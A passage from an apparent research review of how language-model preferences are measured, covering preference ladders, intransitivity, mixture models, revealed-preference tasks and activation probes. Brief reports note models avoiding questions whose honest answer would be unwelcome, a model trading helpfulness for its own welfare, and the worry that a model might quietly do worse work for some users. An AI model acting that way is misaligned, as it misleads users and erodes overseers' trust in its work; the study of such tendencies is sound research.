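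Developers now report related preferences in system cards, the documents that describe a model's testing. In June 2026, Anthropic wrote that Claude Sonnet 5 was more willing than earlier models to give up some helpfulness for changes that would benefit its own welfare. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5* card, from the same month, describes a small shift the other way, towards helping the user over improving the model's own circumstances. These comparisons with earlier models don't show how large a benefit it takes to change either model's choice. Researchers could measure this by describing the benefit at seven tiers and comparing each with the same loss of helpfulness.

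## Why a model's choices fail to line up

About 40 per cent of the curves in the ladder experiment fall at some point, yet the same models pick the higher tier in about 97 per cent of direct comparisons. A good explanation has to account for both figures. The candidates are sampling noise, position and wording effects, preference gaps, faulty tiers, several orderings within one model, and a lack of any stable values.

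The cause need not be specific to language models, since people's choices often fail to line up too. *Boundedly rational expected utility theory* cites a proof by Tversky and Russo that strong stochastic transitivity is equivalent to a condition on shared rivals, namely that if one option does at least as well as another against one rival, it must do so against every rival. On a ladder, if T5 beats T4 directly, it must do at least as well as T4 against the library and every other reference statement. The same paper cites a review that found plentiful evidence that people violate this condition, but little evidence of true cycles.

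### Noise, wording and position

Sampling noise alone can make many curves fail the strict test, but it could have had little effect on the ladder experiment because Ajayi and colleagues ran it at temperature 0. Sampling again in that experiment can change the answer only when the options are nearly tied or the model's written reasoning varies.

Wording is a more likely explanation. Each pair in the ladder experiment appeared in a single wording, which may favour T4 slightly and T5 not at all. Temperature 0 then magnifies the difference. If the model gives T4 a 51 per cent chance against the library in one order, and T5 49 per cent, T4 wins all ten trials in that order and T5 loses all ten. This two-point difference lowers the combined win rate by 50 points.

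A constant position bias is less likely to explain a falling curve. Favoring the first option by the same amount every time raises each tier's chances of being chosen in one order and lowers them in the other. This can flatten a curve balanced across both orders, but position bias can make the curve fall only if it changes from tier to tier.

### Gaps and faulty tiers

Preference gaps fit the two headline figures well. A man who can read a newspaper is better off than one who can only recognise a friend, so direct comparisons between tiers are easy. But there may be no settled answer to whether either outcome is better than a reopened library, in which case forcing a choice produces arbitrary picks. Nobody has checked whether falls occur at the tiers where a model would answer "Equal" if allowed to.

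The property audit was inconclusive for most ladders, so some tiers may be faulty. Direct comparisons would usually expose a faulty tier, unless it has an extra feature that matters only when the tier is compared with certain reference statements.

### No stable values

The most sceptical view is that a model has no lasting preferences and improvises one from each prompt. The best evidence for this, besides the shifts under harmless format changes in *Randomness, Not Representation*, comes from *Benchmarking Large Language Model Rationality Using Measurement Axioms* (Song, Jennings and Davis-Stober, 2026). They had 20 open-weight models choose between gambles and measured the probabilities of the answers. In a further test, 12 of the models saw a record of their ten latest choices before each new question. The record should have helped the models stay consistent, but it reduced the average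 number of conditions in which their choices were free of cycles from 22.7 to 11.1 out of 30.

The choices are too predictable to be pure improvisation, though. A single utility ranking predicted the great majority of held-out choices in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, and tier labels improved predictions on most ladders.

Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, gave five models the same choices with no task and while the models were writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script. Changing the task affected their choices far more than rephrasing the question or changing the temperature. Across 50 outcomes, the broad order of the categories held, but rankings within categories shifted, and the typical exchange rate between outcomes changed by a factor of about 2.5. Exchange rates exaggerate small changes in utility, so the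 underlying shifts may be modest. The models' values seem stable in outline, but the details that a ladder tests seem to change with the task.

### The case for several orderings

In *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, Chawla, Thompson and Young argue that a model contains several orderings, each internally consistent. Their idea comes from voting theory. Suppose three voters rank three options as A, B, C; as B, C, A; and as C, A, B. Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A, so the majority preferences form a cycle even though each voter's ranking is consistent. A language model learns from millions of authors and many paid raters, so its answers might combine their rankings in the same way.

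Researchers tested seven open-weight models of 7 to 35 billion parameters on four tasks with 50 items each. The models chose the funnier of two jokes, which person a runaway car should hit (a dilemma from the Moral Machine, an online experiment about self-driving cars), the larger of two US cities, and the isotope with the longer half-life. The models saw each task's 1,225 pairs in four wordings and both orders.

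To measure inconsistency, Chawla and colleagues rank the items by average win rate. For every three items *i*, *j* and *k*, in that order, they calculate

shortfall = max( max(*p*_ij, *p*_jk) − *p*_ik, 0 )

where *p*_ij is the share of trials in which *i* beats *j*. If one joke beats a second 80 per cent of the time, the second beats a third 70 per cent of the time, and the first beats the third only 65 per cent of the time, the shortfall is 0.15. The test statistic is the average over all triples.

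Chance alone produces some shortfall, so they estimated how much a single noisy ranking would produce. They fitted the closest curve in which the chance of winning never falls as the gap between two items' average win rates grows. They then simulated 1,000 sets of choices from that curve and compared the simulated shortfalls with the real one. The real shortfall was significantly larger for nearly every combination of model and task. The excess persisted within each combination of wording and order, where it was typically 0.02 to 9.2 percentage points.

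They then fit a mixture of Bradley–Terry models:

P(*i* beats *j*) = Σ_k π_k [ α_k/2 + (1 − α_k) σ(θ_ik − θ_jk) ]

On each trial, the language model uses ordering *k* with probability π_k. With probability α_k it then picks either option with equal probability. Otherwise it follows the Bradley–Terry rule and chooses option *i* over option *j* with probability σ(θ_i − θ_j), where θ_i and θ_j are the options' scores in that ordering and σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + *e*^−*x*). The fit allows up to five orderings. Their effective number, exp(−Σ π_k ln π_k), is 1 if one ordering has all the weight and 2 if two share it equally.

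| Model | Moral dilemmas | Jokes | City populations | Half-lives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 14B | 4.89 | 1.64* | 2.99 | 4.08 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 3.86 | 2.00 | 2.18 | 1.99 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 1.93 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 1.00 | 3.12 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 2.43 | 3.49* | 4.86 | 1.00 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 2.81* | 1.88 | 3.03 | 4.48 |
| Qwen 3.6 35B | 2.85 | 1.00 | 1.11 | 2.97* |

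(An asterisk marks a fit that did not converge properly.)

The results for the moral dilemmas are the easiest to interpret. Human answers split into three orderings of whom to protect. The largest, with 59 per cent of the weight, favours children and pregnant women. Another, with 26 per cent, favours doctors and executives over children and pregnant women. Gemma 4 31B has one ordering, which resembles the largest human one (correlation 0.68). Gemma 3 12B's orderings match neither of these two human orderings.

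Chawla and colleagues held out a fifth of the pairs at a time. In most cases, the mixture predicted the held-out pairs at least as well as a single Bradley–Terry model did, with the largest gains on moral dilemmas and half-lives.

### What the mixture study leaves open

Chawla and colleagues state that all random utility models obey strong stochastic transitivity, and conclude that no single ordering can explain their data. That holds only if the noise has the same distribution for every item. As Makhijani and Ugander (2018) point out in *Social Choice Random Utility Models of Intransitive Pairwise Comparisons*, unequal noise can even produce cycles. Their example uses four dice:

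| Die | Faces |
|---|---|
| A | 4, 4, 4, 4, 0, 0 |
| B | 3, 3, 3, 3, 3, 3 |
| C | 6, 6, 2, 2, 2, 2 |
| D | 5, 5, 5, 1, 1, 1 |

A beats B, B beats C, C beats D and D beats A, each two times in three.

The test does not rule out the Thurstone model that Mazeika and colleagues fit, because that model gives each outcome its own spread. Chawla and colleagues did not include it when they compared predictions. *Measuring Stochastic Rationality* (2023) describes a broader alternative, the moderate utility model, which divides the difference in utility between two options by a distance specific to that pair. This makes similar options easier to compare than dissimilar ones, so the model suits ladders. It has a single ordering but can still violate strong stochastic transitivity.

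Neither the Thurstone model nor the moderate utility model allows true cycles, because the option with the higher mean or utility always wins more than half the time. Counting cycles would therefore be a better test. Chawla and colleagues give one example, in which GPT-OSS 20B would sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, the executive rather than an old woman, but the old woman rather than the athlete. This is only one cycle among 19,600 triples, so it proves little. Their appendix lists a measure of cycles, but the published results don't include it.

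The check on position effects is also incomplete, because the lower-numbered item always comes first within each fixed order, so position bias is still present. Suppose jokes 1, 2 and 3 have true scores of 0, 2.5 and 1.5, and coming first adds 1 to a joke's log-odds. Joke 2 then beats joke 3 88 per cent of the time, and joke 3 beats joke 1 62 per cent of the time. Joke 2 should therefore beat joke 1 at least 88 per cent of the time, but it does so only 82 per cent of the time, even though the true scores give a single consistent ranking. Pooling both orders removes this problem but brings back any differences between wordings. The cleanest test would fix the wording, pool the orders and draw new letters for every trial.

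The mixture also leaves much of the inconsistency unexplained. In eight of the 28 fits, it has only one ordering, and a single ordering in this model cannot violate strong stochastic transitivity. Yet the excess shortfall in those eight cases averages 3.3 percentage points, compared with 4.1 in the other cases with published figures, so something other than multiple orderings must contribute to the shortfall. OLMo 3 7B, for example, has one ordering on half-lives and an excess of 7.7 points, among the largest in the study.

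The fit looks the same on factual tasks as on jokes and moral dilemmas, so finding several orderings on a moral task doesn't show that a model holds several sets of values. The average effective number of orderings is 2.4 on jokes and moral dilemmas and 2.3 on cities and half-lives, where there is one right answer and no values are involved. DeepSeek-R1 14B, for example, ranks Denver, the nineteenth-largest US city, third in two of its orderings and forty-first in its main one. Chawla and colleagues call the multiple orderings on factual tasks "structured confusion" and apply the idea of plural values only to the other tasks. They acknowledge that the orderings lack independent validation and that correlated noise could produce the same pattern.

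Even the number of orderings is uncertain. In simulations, the method worked well with up to three orderings but less well with five, and two of the estimates are close to five. Different mixtures can also fit the same data. A model that ranks the options A, B, C half the time and C, B, A the other half picks each option in every pair 50 per cent of the time. So does a model that splits evenly between B, A, C and C, A, B. *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry Model* (2026) notes that working out whether the parameters have a unique solution is harder for mixtures than for a single model.

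Wasson and colleagues provide the strongest evidence against the mixture explanation. Any fixed mixture of rankings would pass their test, including every mixture of Bradley–Terry models, but most of their sets of moral choices failed. Since they read probabilities directly, a tiny violation was enough to fail. Song and colleagues applied the same kind of test to gambles, and about nine sets in ten passed. However, a model that picks each option half the time passes automatically, and the pass rate rose when the temperature was raised, which pushes choices towards an even split.

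What survives is a narrower finding: one ranking with equal noise on every item describes these models' choices poorly.

### Why a fixed mixture cannot bend a ladder

Even if a model contains several orderings, they would not by themselves explain falling curves. The following argument is original to this report. Let θ_tk and θ_rk be the scores of tier *t* and the reference statement in ordering *k*.

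1. If every ordering ranks the tiers correctly, θ_tk never falls as *t* rises, so neither does α_k/2 + (1 − α_k) σ(θ_tk − θ_rk).
2. The win rate is the average of these curves with fixed weights π_k, and such an average of curves that never fall never falls either.

The orderings may disagree completely about the library, but this changes only the height and shape of the curve, not its direction. Temperature 0 doesn't change the result, because always taking the more likely letter turns a rising curve into one that jumps from 0 to 1 and stays there.

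A fixed mixture of orderings might include some that rank the tiers wrongly, but direct comparisons limit the effect, as they do for noise. No fall can be larger than the rate at which the model picks the lower of the two tiers in a direct comparison, and that rate is usually small.

The argument breaks down if the weights depend on the pair. Suppose one ordering cares most about the man's life and another about public services, and mentioning a book makes the second more influential:

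| Tier | Win rate in ordering 1 | Win rate in ordering 2 | Weight of ordering 1 | Combined win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T4, recognising a friend | 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.7 | 0.69 |
| T5, reading a book | 0.95 | 0.30 | 0.3 | 0.50 |

The model prefers T5 to T4 in both orderings, so direct comparisons between the tiers are correct, but the curve falls by 19 points. This would explain both headline figures.

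There is some evidence that weights shift in this way. Song and colleagues used gambles in which a slightly better chance of winning comes with a slightly smaller prize. Psychologists have found that people sometimes choose the bigger prize when the chances are close and the better chance when they are far apart, which produces cycles in a predictable direction. Of the 330 cycles in the models' choices, 222 ran in that direction, though 54 of those came from a single model, Qwen 3 30B. Trhlik and colleagues also show that context matters, but they varied the task, not the rival option. Nobody has directly tested whether a reference statement changes how a model weighs a tier.

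### Disagreement in the training text

Ajayi and colleagues think coherence differs between topics because models reproduce disagreements in the training text. They argue that noise alone would lower coherence evenly across topics.

Some topics have too few ladders to establish such differences. Noise may also affect topics unevenly, because it causes more falls where tiers are close in value to each other or to a reference statement, and both gaps can vary by topic.

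The mechanism also has a problem. People disagree about how much personal freedom matters compared with a strong economy, but most agree that more freedom is better than less, so by the derivation above, a model that mixed their views in fixed proportions would still produce a rising curve. To prevent this, disagreement would have to change the order of the tiers, which direct comparisons would reveal, or make the mix of views vary from pair to pair. Ajayi and colleagues suggest something close to the second possibility, that each comparison may activate a different response to the framing.

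A direct test would be to train small models on texts that differ only in how much their authors disagree about a topic, then compare the curves. An easier test would be to measure human disagreement about each reference statement, using many more ladders per topic, and see whether it predicts the falls.

Their other proposal is that reasoning brings out structure that already exists. The best evidence for this is that even GPT-5.4 Nano orders the tiers well without reasoning. But a model can order the tiers well without having a settled position for the library among them, and reasoning might create that position on the spot.

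One could fit the closest rising curve to the answers given without reasoning and compare where it crosses one half with where the curves with reasoning do. If reasoning reveals an existing order, the crossing points should fall at about the same tiers. If reasoning constructs a new order, they should move, perhaps differently each time the model reasons.

### Telling the explanations apart

Each explanation predicts something different about when and where curves fall:

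| Explanation | Expected pattern |
|---|---|
| Sampling noise | Falls become rarer and smaller with more independent answers |
| Wording or position | Falls disappear on averaging over new wordings, new letters and both orders |
| Preference gaps | Falls occur at tiers where the model would choose a neutral answer |
| Faulty tiers | The same step falls against many reference statements and in many models |
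| Several orderings with fixed weights | No fall exceeds the error rate in direct comparisons of the same tiers |
| Orderings whose weights depend on the pair | Falls survive rewording and occur with reference statements related to the tier |
| No stable values | Rewording reverses even choices between outcomes of very different value |

A follow-up to the ladder experiment could test several of these with relatively few calls. A model with an average score has about 1,200 falling curves. For one fall from each curve, comparing its two tiers with the same reference statement in four new wordings and both orders would take 16 calls, or about 19,000 calls across all the curves. Some falls would shrink when retested simply because the researchers had selected them for being falls, so they should also retest an equal number of steps that did not fall in the same way. That would bring the total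 to about 38,000 calls, less than a tenth of the original 420,000.

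## Checking the curve against other evidence

A preference curve can pass every consistency test without measuring what a model values. Suppose a model always picks the longer of two statements. Its choices never form a cycle, because length puts all statements in a single order, and a utility function that counts letters predicts every choice. If the better tiers of a ladder are also longer, none of the model's curves on that ladder will fall.

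The eye-operation ladder would only partly expose this model. In direct comparisons between tiers, the model would pick the man who makes out furniture (T3) over the man who reads a newspaper, because T3 has the longest text. But every tier is longer than the sentence about the library, so the model would pick the man over the library every time, and the flat curve would pass the strict test.

A good statistical fit does little to rule out other explanations for the curve, and stable answers under rewording do only slightly more. Better evidence comes from planting a known preference in the model and checking whether the comparisons recover it, from asking about the same preference by a different method, and above all from observing what the model does when nobody is asking about its preferences.

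### Why a good fit proves little

Ajayi and colleagues cite Isaacs (2014) for the objection that one can fit a utility function to almost any set of choices. One way is to split the options. If a model picks the library over T5, T5 over T4, and T4 over the library, no three numbers can represent its choices. But if "T5 when the alternative is T4" and "T5 when the alternative is the library" count as different outcomes, there are six outcomes instead of three, and giving each chosen outcome a utility of 1 and each rejected one a utility of 0 fits perfectly. A random utility model makes fitting easier still, because it can attribute any choice it gets wrong to noise.

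This objection is weaker against Mazeika and colleagues than it may seem, because they give each outcome the same mean and spread in every comparison and test the fit on held-out pairs. A utility function that treated each option as new in each pair could not predict those held-out choices. Their result therefore shows that the choices largely follow a shared order. It can't show what the order is based on, since a model that prefers longer statements would also score almost 100 per cent on this test.

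### Stability under rewording

GPT-4o's utilities in *Utility Engineering* changed little under rewording and translation, so one particular prompt is unlikely to have produced the ranking. However, a preference for longer statements would probably persist too, because a sentence that is long in English is usually long in Spanish. For a ladder, it is more useful to check whether the model switches from the reference statement to the tiers at the same point in every version.

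Other tests have found less stability. *Probing the Preferences of a Language Model* adapts a human wellbeing questionnaire for language models. Tagliabue and Dung asked three Claude models and an open model, Hermes 3, to rate their agreement with its 42 statements on a scale from 1 to 7. They then repeated the questionnaire with irrelevant additions to the prompt, such as an instruction to put a flower emoji after every word. The additions generally changed the scores, but the answers kept some more specific patterns and did not simply become random.

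Passing a rewording test shows that the choices depend on something the versions share. That may be the meaning, but it may also be length, emotional tone or a topic the model learned to favour in training.

### Recovering a planted preference

One can check a set of scales by weighing an object of known weight. In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, Joy Buchanan and Joshua Foster did much the same with attitudes to risk. Their models chose between two investments, each described by its expected return μ and standard deviation σ, both in per cent. They assumed that the value of an investment is

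*V* = μ − β(μ² + σ²)

where a higher β means a stronger aversion to risk. They then trained Llama 3.1 8B towards two different values of β, one close to indifference about risk and one more cautious. The two attitudes can lead to opposite choices, as in this invented pair:

| Target β | Value of a 6% return with σ = 15 | Value of a 10% return with σ = 40 | Better investment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 5.97 | 9.83 | the riskier |
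| 0.0045 | 4.83 | 2.35 | the safer |

Training adjusted the model's weights until the difference in log-odds between the letters A and B matched a multiple of the difference in *V*. With the multiples the two models reached, the first should pick the riskier investment about 98 per cent of the time, and the second the safer one about 86 per cent of the time.

Buchanan and Foster then estimated β from investments left out of training. They regressed the log-odds on the differences in μ and in μ² + σ², then divided the second slope by the first and reversed the sign. The estimates, 0.000087 and 0.004560, missed their targets by 13 and 1.3 per cent. Training had moved β a long way from the untrained model's value of about 0.009.

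Using the paper's own standard errors, the estimates are about 4.3 and 3.5 standard errors from their targets. Both targets therefore lie outside the 95 per cent confidence intervals, although the paper states that they lie within them. The differences are still small, and the estimation method may not have caused them. If the training stopped slightly short of its target, the estimate could describe the model better than the target does.

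This is good evidence that the method can recover a utility function when a model's choices follow one. But the test is close to the easiest possible case, because the training imposed the same equation that the estimation fits. It can't show that a model without that training has such a function.

A similar test for ladders would be to train one small model to switch from the library to the man between T4 and T5, and another to do the same but switch back at T6. The first should pass the strict test, with its even split between T4 and T5, and the second should fail at T6. One could also test this more easily, without training, by telling a model to play someone who sees no value in eyesight beyond recognising faces and checking that the curve goes flat after T4.

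### Irrelevant features that change the choice

Buchanan and Foster also tested whether choices stay the same when something irrelevant changes, and the models did badly. When both options were the same investment, an unbiased model would give each letter half the probability. GPT-4o split its choices about 99.5 to 0.5 on average. Among the untrained models, Llama 3.1 8B came closest to an even split, at about 58 to 42.

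They consider this bias harmless because either letter leads to the same investment, and they write that it appears only when the two investments are identical. But in their summary they extend this to "nearly identical" options, where the bias is large enough to matter. For Qwen 3 14B, position shifted the log-odds by at least 7.7 on average, while one extra percentage point of expected return shifted them by 0.63. If position had the same effect between different investments, it would match the effect of about 12 percentage points of return. On a ladder, even a much smaller bias could determine the choices near the even split.

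Adding a third investment that is clearly worse than the other two should not affect the choice between them. GPT-4o's average score on this test corresponds to changing the odds by a factor of about 5.6, enough to turn an even choice into an 85 to 15 split. A neutral answer is also a third option and could change how often the model picks the tier over the reference statement, which is another reason to offer it only in a separate run.

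The score for this test partly reflects how strong a model's preferences are. A score of 1 means that the third option made no difference. When Buchanan and Foster trained three models that differed only in the strength of their preferences, the score fell from 0.95 for the weakest preferences to 0.86 and then to 0.50 for the strongest. Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.92 before training, the best of the 12 untrained models, but it also had the weakest preferences of the seven open models.

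The final training runs rewarded the models for treating identical options alike and for ignoring a worse third option, so their good scores on these tests are weak evidence of how a model behaves when training only installs a preference. Earlier versions, trained with a simpler objective, recovered the target β about as well but scored only 0.59 and 0.36 on the third-option test, which shows that a model can have an accurately planted preference and still react strongly to an option that should not matter.

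### Asking for a price

If a curve reflects a stable value, a different kind of question should give a similar answer. Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, tested this with prices. They gave six language models a description of what a person wants and asked two kinds of question about flights, apartments and hotels. In the first, the models had to state the most the person would pay for an item. In the second, they saw two items with listed prices and had to state how much the second price would have to change to make the person indifferent between them.

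Suppose a model says that a traveller would pay up to $400 for a morning flight and $520 for an evening flight. The morning flight costs $300 and the evening flight $350. The traveller gains $100 of value from the first and $170 from the second, so the two would be equally attractive if the evening flight cost $70 more. If the model answers $20 when asked directly for this price increase, its answer is $50 lower than its valuations imply.

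Ford and colleagues also compared direct answers with answers built up in steps. The price change that makes flights A and C equally attractive should equal the sum of the changes from A to B and from B to C. Finally, they fitted a single set of dollar values to all the average answers and measured the remaining error. Because they averaged repeated answers to each question, random variation could not explain a persistent error.

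They found large and persistent inconsistencies, especially between the two kinds of question. A model can rank items without cycles and still fail this test, because a consistent order puts few limits on the amounts. The result therefore casts more doubt on exchange rates than on rankings.

This evidence about a model's own preferences is also indirect, since the models were estimating what somebody else would pay. A model could misjudge a stranger's budget for flights and still have settled views about libraries and eyesight. To test a ladder in the same way, one could ask for the most a charity should pay for each tier and each reference statement. If T4 narrowly beats the library in the forced choices, it should also get a slightly higher price. A mismatch would show that at least one of the two types of question measures the preferences inaccurately, but not which one.

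### Choices with consequences

When a model picks a statement about a blind man, it doesn't have to do anything afterwards. In other experiments, the model's choice affects the rest of the conversation.

Tagliabue and Dung asked three Claude models what they would most like to talk about, then let each model explore four virtual rooms of letters to answer. One room held letters about the model's stated interests, and the others held coding problems, repetitive tasks and hostile criticism. In some sessions, entering a room cost coins, and the stated-interests room cost ten times as much as the criticism room. In others, entering a room earned coins, and the criticism room paid ten times as much as the stated-interests room. The table gives the average number of letters read per session, first for stated interests and then for criticism.

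| Model | No coins | Entry costs coins | Entry earns coins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 4.6 and 2.0 | 6.0 and 4.0 | 3.6 and 3.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 9.8 and 2.3 | 3.8 and 3.6 | 2.5 and 4.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | about 2.6 and 2.4 | 3.3 and 2.8 | 2.3 and 5.8 |

Without coins, the two newer models clearly favoured the topics they had named, while Sonnet 3.7 read letters of all four kinds about equally often. This test is more demanding than asking more questions, because the models had to act on their interests over many steps.

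The sessions with coins are harder to interpret. Tagliabue and Dung are impressed that Opus 4 kept visiting its favourite room at ten times the price. But it started with 200 coins, and even if it had paid the entry fee again for every letter, its average session would have cost 194. It never had to give up one room to afford another. The coins also had no stated purpose, and the models often misunderstood the rules or got stuck in loops. A better design would make the budget tight and raise the price in several steps to produce a curve of visits against price.

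Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, tested 20 models on a wider range of choices. Each model named the task it preferred in the first line of its reply and then had to start on it. In one experiment, the models chose between two versions of the same task, one with twice as many items as the other. Some tasks were tedious, such as sorting words alphabetically, and others were creative, such as writing crossword clues. For most tasks, the shorter version had between 5 and 80 items.

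With output length held equal, the models usually chose the shorter version more often when the task was tedious. A general preference for shorter outputs can't explain this, since it would affect both kinds of task. The difference tended to be larger in more capable models. Its correlation with a capability index was 0.83 among the nine models that always reason before answering. Among the nine that don't, it was 0.58, which is not statistically significant.

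In another experiment, the models chose which of two questions to answer. All 20 tended to avoid questions to which an honest answer would be unwelcome. The average effect was 310 points on the Elo scale used in chess, which means that a model would choose an otherwise similar question over one of these about 86 per cent of the time. Few people would expect a model to say it has this preference, so a direct question might miss it.

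Nearly every model's favourite questions were ones that Wang and colleagues call "leisure". To make these questions, the researchers let models write about anything they liked, then used a language model to work out questions that would lead to such texts. The other questions came from people on Quora, so the models may have favoured the leisure questions partly because a language model wrote them. The same study found that models prefer well-written questions, and Żatuchin's reanalysis of choices between human and model texts examines a similar preference. Having a language model rewrite the Quora questions in the same style as the leisure questions would help settle whether model authorship affected the choices.

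Having the model perform the task makes its choice more meaningful, but the model still states its preference first, as in an ordinary forced choice. Repeating the same pairs without having the model perform the task would show how much the consequence matters. If the answers hardly changed, that would support using ladders, because it would suggest that models choose the same way whether or not their choices have consequences.

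Wang and colleagues also found that more capable models formed fewer cycles on the Quora questions, with a correlation of −0.67. On a set of professional tasks, most of the correlation disappeared when they left out models with a strong position bias, leaving −0.25. The link between capability and coherence that Mazeika and colleagues reported therefore holds for some choices with consequences, but part of it may come from weak models that favour options in one position.

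### When other players are involved

Preferences measured in simple choices may not predict behaviour in more complicated situations. In *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026) gave three language models 15 short tests of how much weight each model gives to its own earnings, a partner's earnings, equality and the environment. The models then played three games in which these aims conflict, such as one about contributing to a shared fund. Preferences estimated from the tests did not consistently predict what the models did in the games.

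A model's moves can also be a poor guide to its preferences. Suppose each token a player gives to the fund returns 0.6 tokens to that player and 0.7 to the partner. The player loses 0.4 tokens for each one given, so a generous player might give and a selfish one would not. But if the partner copies the player's last move, the player gets back 0.7 tokens in the next round for each one given now. A selfish player who thinks ahead will then give too, and a generous player who misreads the rules may not.

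Abels and colleagues therefore estimated preferences together with the ways decisions can go wrong. Their statistical model allows a player to look only one round ahead, give less weight to later rounds, tend to repeat its last move, and sometimes choose at random. When fitted to one game, it predicted moves in the others with some success. This suggests that the games captured something lasting about how the language models decide that the short tests had partly missed.

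A failed prediction from a ladder has at least two possible causes. The curve may not reflect a preference that carries over to other settings, or the preference may carry over but the model plans badly. Simple decisions with clear consequences are a better first test than games, because they leave less room for planning errors.

### Does a preference have to act as an incentive?

People often work harder for something they want. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman tested whether language models do too. The utilities they had fitted for seven models predicted about 94 per cent of held-out choices. They used these utilities to find outcomes in each model's top and bottom thirds, then asked the model to write essays, translations, grant proposals and reports on technical failures for a competition. If its text won, a sponsor would fund one of these outcomes.

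Three other language models judged pairs of texts written under conditions that differed only in the outcome promised to the writer, without seeing the promise. Excluding ties, the text written for the preferred outcome won 51.2 per cent of the 8,400 comparisons, with a confidence interval from 48.7 to 53.6 per cent. None of the 28 combinations of model and task showed a reliable effect. The models that wrote the texts also did no better when promised a highly preferred outcome than when promised nothing.

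Other changes to the prompt did affect quality:

| Change to the prompt | How often the changed version won |
|---|---|
| A preferred outcome instead of a less preferred one | 51.2% |
| An appeal to make a real effort | 76.8% |
| "World-class" writer instead of "skilled" writer | 61.2% |
| A harmful cause instead of no cause | 40.5% |

These comparisons rule out the simplest explanations for the null result. The models had room to improve, the judges could detect better writing, and the models did not ignore the promised outcome, since harmful causes made their writing worse. Even at the top of its confidence interval, the effect of a preferred outcome is about an eighth of the effect of an appeal for effort, measured in log-odds.

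Some doubts remain. Three of the four groups of outcomes were about saving lives, so the "less preferred" outcome was often still a good one. The appeal for effort is also an instruction, and models are heavily trained to follow instructions. The harmful causes may have triggered a reaction close to a refusal rather than a comparison of outcomes.

The result is still strong evidence against treating fitted utilities as goals that a model pursues whenever it can, but much weaker evidence against treating them as preferences. People can prefer one outcome to another without working harder for it. A translator may care more about ending malaria than about reopening a library, yet translate equally well for both charities, out of professional pride or because the contract requires it. Developers also have good reason to train models to work equally well for causes they rank differently, because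 few customers would accept worse work for causes that the model ranks low.

A curve used to forecast how an AI agent will divide a budget has to predict decisions, while one used to check whether a model will quietly do worse work for some users has to predict effort. The evidence so far is better for decisions. According to Zhou and Ackerman, a 2026 study by Slama and colleagues found that models' preferences matched the advice they gave on donations and the requests they refused, but had mixed or no effects on how well they performed tasks. The room experiment fits this pattern for two of its three models, but the games are an exception.

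Many of the preferences that forced choices have found are dispositions to choose one thing over another when both are on offer. Most of them don't yet qualify as preferences if the word means a disposition to bring something about by any available means. The first sense is enough for most uses of a ladder, as long as nobody draws conclusions about motivation from it.

### Looking inside the model

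Researchers can also look for the preference in a model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing a prompt. In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) had two open models, Gemma-3-27B and Qwen-3.5-122B, choose between pairs of tasks. They fitted a utility to each task from these choices, then trained a probe, a weighted sum of the activations, to predict a task's utility when the model has read only that task. The probe's weights also define a direction in activation space.

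On tasks the probe had not seen, its predictions correlated with the fitted utilities at 0.87 for Gemma and 0.94 for Qwen. The correlations were still 0.83 and 0.87 when the tasks came from topics left out of training. A similar formula based on a separate model's summary of the text did worse, so the probe picked up something beyond the subject of the task.

To test whether the model uses this information, Gilg and colleagues changed the activations. While Gemma read two tasks, they pushed the activations for one task along the probe's direction and those for the other the opposite way. The model picked the first task between about 1 and 99 per cent of the time, depending on the direction of the push. Pushes of the same size in a random direction had no effect. The method didn't work on Qwen, for reasons that are still unclear.

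The preferences also depended on the character the model was playing. When Gemma played its default character, a helpful assistant, its probe scored harmful tasks 4.52 points lower than harmless ones. When it was prompted to play an evil character, the probe scored harmful tasks 1.15 points higher than harmless ones. With the formula based on text alone, the difference also moved in this direction, from −3.23 to −1.01, but stayed negative. The words of the prompt can therefore explain part of the shift, though probably not all of it.

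A probe trained on the assistant weakly predicted the evil character's preferences, with a correlation of 0.24. The two characters' preferences had a correlation of −0.15, so the probe wasn't just predicting what the assistant would prefer. Different characters seem to share some of the mechanisms behind preferences. The sharing has limits, though, since probes did not transfer in either direction for a version of Qwen that further training had turned into a sadist.

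A preference curve therefore describes a model in a particular role. A ladder whose prompt assigns no role measures the default assistant, and the curve may not hold when a user has the model play a doctor or a villain.

### What a probe can confirm

A probe trained on a model's choices isn't independent evidence of what those choices mean. If a model preferred long statements, the probe would learn to detect length. It would predict new choices very well, and shifting the activations along the probe's direction might well change what the model picks. Neither result would show that the model cares about anything the statements describe.

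The probe in *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* also separates true statements from false ones. Gilg and colleagues take this as a sign that it detects a general sense of good and bad. It could also mean that the probe responds to whatever training has rewarded, including correct answers and acceptable tasks, which is broader than preference.

A similar problem affects Bianco and Shiller's study of described pain and pleasure. Their probes perfectly separated prompts about pain from prompts about pleasure in the first two layers of Gemma-2-9B, where the model has done little processing of the words. Simple counts of words and word pairs in the prompt also separated them well. Changing the activations in later layers shifted the model's choices, which is better evidence that the model uses the information. But the model almost always avoided the option with pain, however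 mild, so its choices did not follow the graded scale that the probes found in its activations.

Probes are more convincing when they are trained on data unrelated to the ladder. One could train a probe on choices between everyday tasks, such as solving an equation or writing a poem, and then apply it to the seven tiers of the eye-operation ladder. If its scores rose from T1 to T7, this would be evidence of a general sense of better and worse that doesn't depend on the ladder's comparisons. Checking whether the scores fall at the same tiers as the curves would be even more informative. If the scores rise smoothly while the curve falls, the problem probably arises when the model compares the tier with the reference statement, not when it reads the tier.

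### Validating a new ladder

The following procedure covers the main checks for one ladder with five reference statements. It takes about 600 calls, whereas Ajayi and colleagues used 4,200 per ladder.

1. Decide what the curve should predict, and write down in advance between which two tiers the model will switch for each reference statement. A pilot with one wording is enough for this.
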